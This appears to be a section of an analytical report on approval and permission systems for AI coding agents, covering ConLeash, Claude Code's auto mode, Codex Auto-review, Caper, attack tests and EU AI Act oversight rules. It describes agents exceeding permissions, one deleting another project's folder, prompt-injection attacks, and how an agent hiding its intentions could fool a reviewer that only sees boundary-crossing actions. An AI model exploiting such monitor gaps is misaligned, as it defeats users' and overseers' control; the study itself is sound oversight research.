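Sixteen people took part in the user study. In six of the nine tasks, Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with a simpler system whose "Always Allow" option covered everything a tool could do. Each person completed three of these tasks with each system, and the researchers balanced which tasks and which system came first.

Participants chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the simpler system. Those permissions let 41.9% of tool actions run without another prompt. Fifteen participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. In the remaining three tasks, ConLeash correctly turned 45 of the participants' 48 written rules into enforceable ones. The failures came from vague rules such as "don't touch my photos".

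These results show that people will use narrower permissions when software offers them at the right moment. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the main behavioural results are counts of permissions, not of dangerous actions stopped. Only 3 of the 16 participants said before the study that they read prompts carefully, so some may have picked a limit as casually as they used to click "Always Allow". A casual choice does less damage with ConLeash because the permission covers less.

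ConLeash might still interrupt people often. When Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions containing 1,435 tool actions, ConLeash detected 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond what the user had previously allowed. If each detection raised a prompt, the user would answer about one prompt for every five actions. ConLeash also uses an AI model to classify actions, which took 4.7 seconds per action in the tests, though caching could reduce the delay.

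The shop's migration would be a difficult case for ConLeash because the command `npm run migrate` doesn't specify a database. A permission limited to the test database would help only if ConLeash could determine which database the command would reach.

### Letting software review first

In Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review, an AI model decides on most of the requests that would otherwise go to a person. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and asked the user after the other 3. At 3 prompts per 10,000 actions, a developer whose sessions had 60 actions each would see about one prompt every 56 sessions.

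#### Anthropic's comparison of real sessions

Anthropic's classifier did much better than human testers in the company's controlled experiment. The company's analysis of flagged sessions also favoured the classifier. These sessions came from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. An AI model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, on a severity scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

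Unrequested harm of at least that severity occurred in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic says manual approval did worse at every severity level it tested.

The comparison doesn't give the rate of harm among all sessions. Suppose ten sessions in each mode caused serious harm, but the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The percentages would match Anthropic's even though both modes had caused equal harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out.

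The manual sessions may also have involved riskier work, since Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves. The AI model's ratings add uncertainty because Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with them. A fairer comparison would randomly assign users to the two modes and have people grade a sample of all sessions without knowing which mode was used.

#### Tests with deliberate attacks

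To test Anthropic's classifier, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier after seeing some of the attacks it had missed, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. But these attacks were more malicious than what Claude would normally do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

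Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, another outside company, to test whether hostile text in web pages and other material could make an agent do something harmful. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without permission checks, so the test provides little evidence of what auto mode added. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate fell by more than two-thirds, from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

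#### What outside researchers found

In *Options, Not Clicks*, auto mode stopped only 6 of the 291 actions that went beyond a user's earlier permission. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder deleted another project's folder, and auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation. Li and colleagues don't regard the low figure as a fault, because auto mode's classifier checks for risky actions, while ConLeash checks for actions outside an earlier permission. Many of the 291 actions were probably harmless, but the deletion shows why the difference can matter.

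*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces an approval system called Caper and compares it with six existing ones, including auto mode. Caper runs a command inside a copy of the agent's workspace with the network switched off. It then gives an AI reviewer a short report of what the command did, such as which files it deleted and which servers it tried to contact. If the reviewer blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace.

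In one set of 102 tasks, the user asked the agent to run a program that contained a hidden harmful action. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of these tasks with the existing systems and in 7.8% with Caper. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of those. In a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% to 21.2% with the existing systems and in 6.7% with Caper.

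The test of auto mode used Anthropic's software and rules but an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the product Anthropic's customers use. Wu and colleagues also designed the tasks with hidden harm to expose the weakness that Caper addresses, and ran each task only once per system. Still, the results support judging a command by its effects. In the shop example, a report that `npm run migrate` had tried to connect to shop-production would give a reviewer, human or AI, the fact missing from the prompt. However, commands that need the network can't finish inside the copy unless Caper lets some connections through, and Caper can't undo the changes those connections make elsewhere.

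#### Where Auto-review stops looking

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It also approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved. Trębacz and colleagues use this second figure as a measure of convenience. It shows how often Auto-review agreed with those users, but not whether the users were right.

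According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary, so an agent that deletes the wrong file inside its permitted folder won't trigger a review. Trębacz and colleagues add that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review, and that an agent hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless.

#### When the decision returns to a person

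Codex automatically stops the session after repeated denials. Claude Code instead goes back to asking the user for approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic's fallback brings in a human reviewer when something may be wrong, so reviewers should see fewer routine prompts and a larger share of dangerous ones. But they may have been doing other work and know little about what the agent has done. A list of the blocked actions and the classifier's reasons would help them more than the next command alone. Without that list, they may assume the software is overcautious and approve whatever lets the agent continue.

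Claude Code can also fail to get a verdict, for instance because a connection drops. According to Anthropic, it then denies the action if the server was responsible for the review. This delays the user somewhat but keeps an unreviewed command from running.

#### The rollout

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default on its individual and Team plans. Later versions extended the default to terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-data rules. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

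Many users now have to opt in to reviewing actions one by one. Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace human review of sensitive operations. A developer can follow that advice by adding a rule that requires her approval before every migration, since such rules still trigger a prompt in auto mode. The prompt would be rare, and she would have set it up herself because she considered the action dangerous.

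### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

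The article doesn't set a minimum detection rate or limit how many decisions one person may review. Reviewers can have an approval prompt and a stop button and still approve nearly every dangerous action, so a company would need other evidence that oversight is effective, such as reviewers' results on planted test items.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 14 would probably cover an agent that ranked the shop's job applicants, but not the shop's coding agent.
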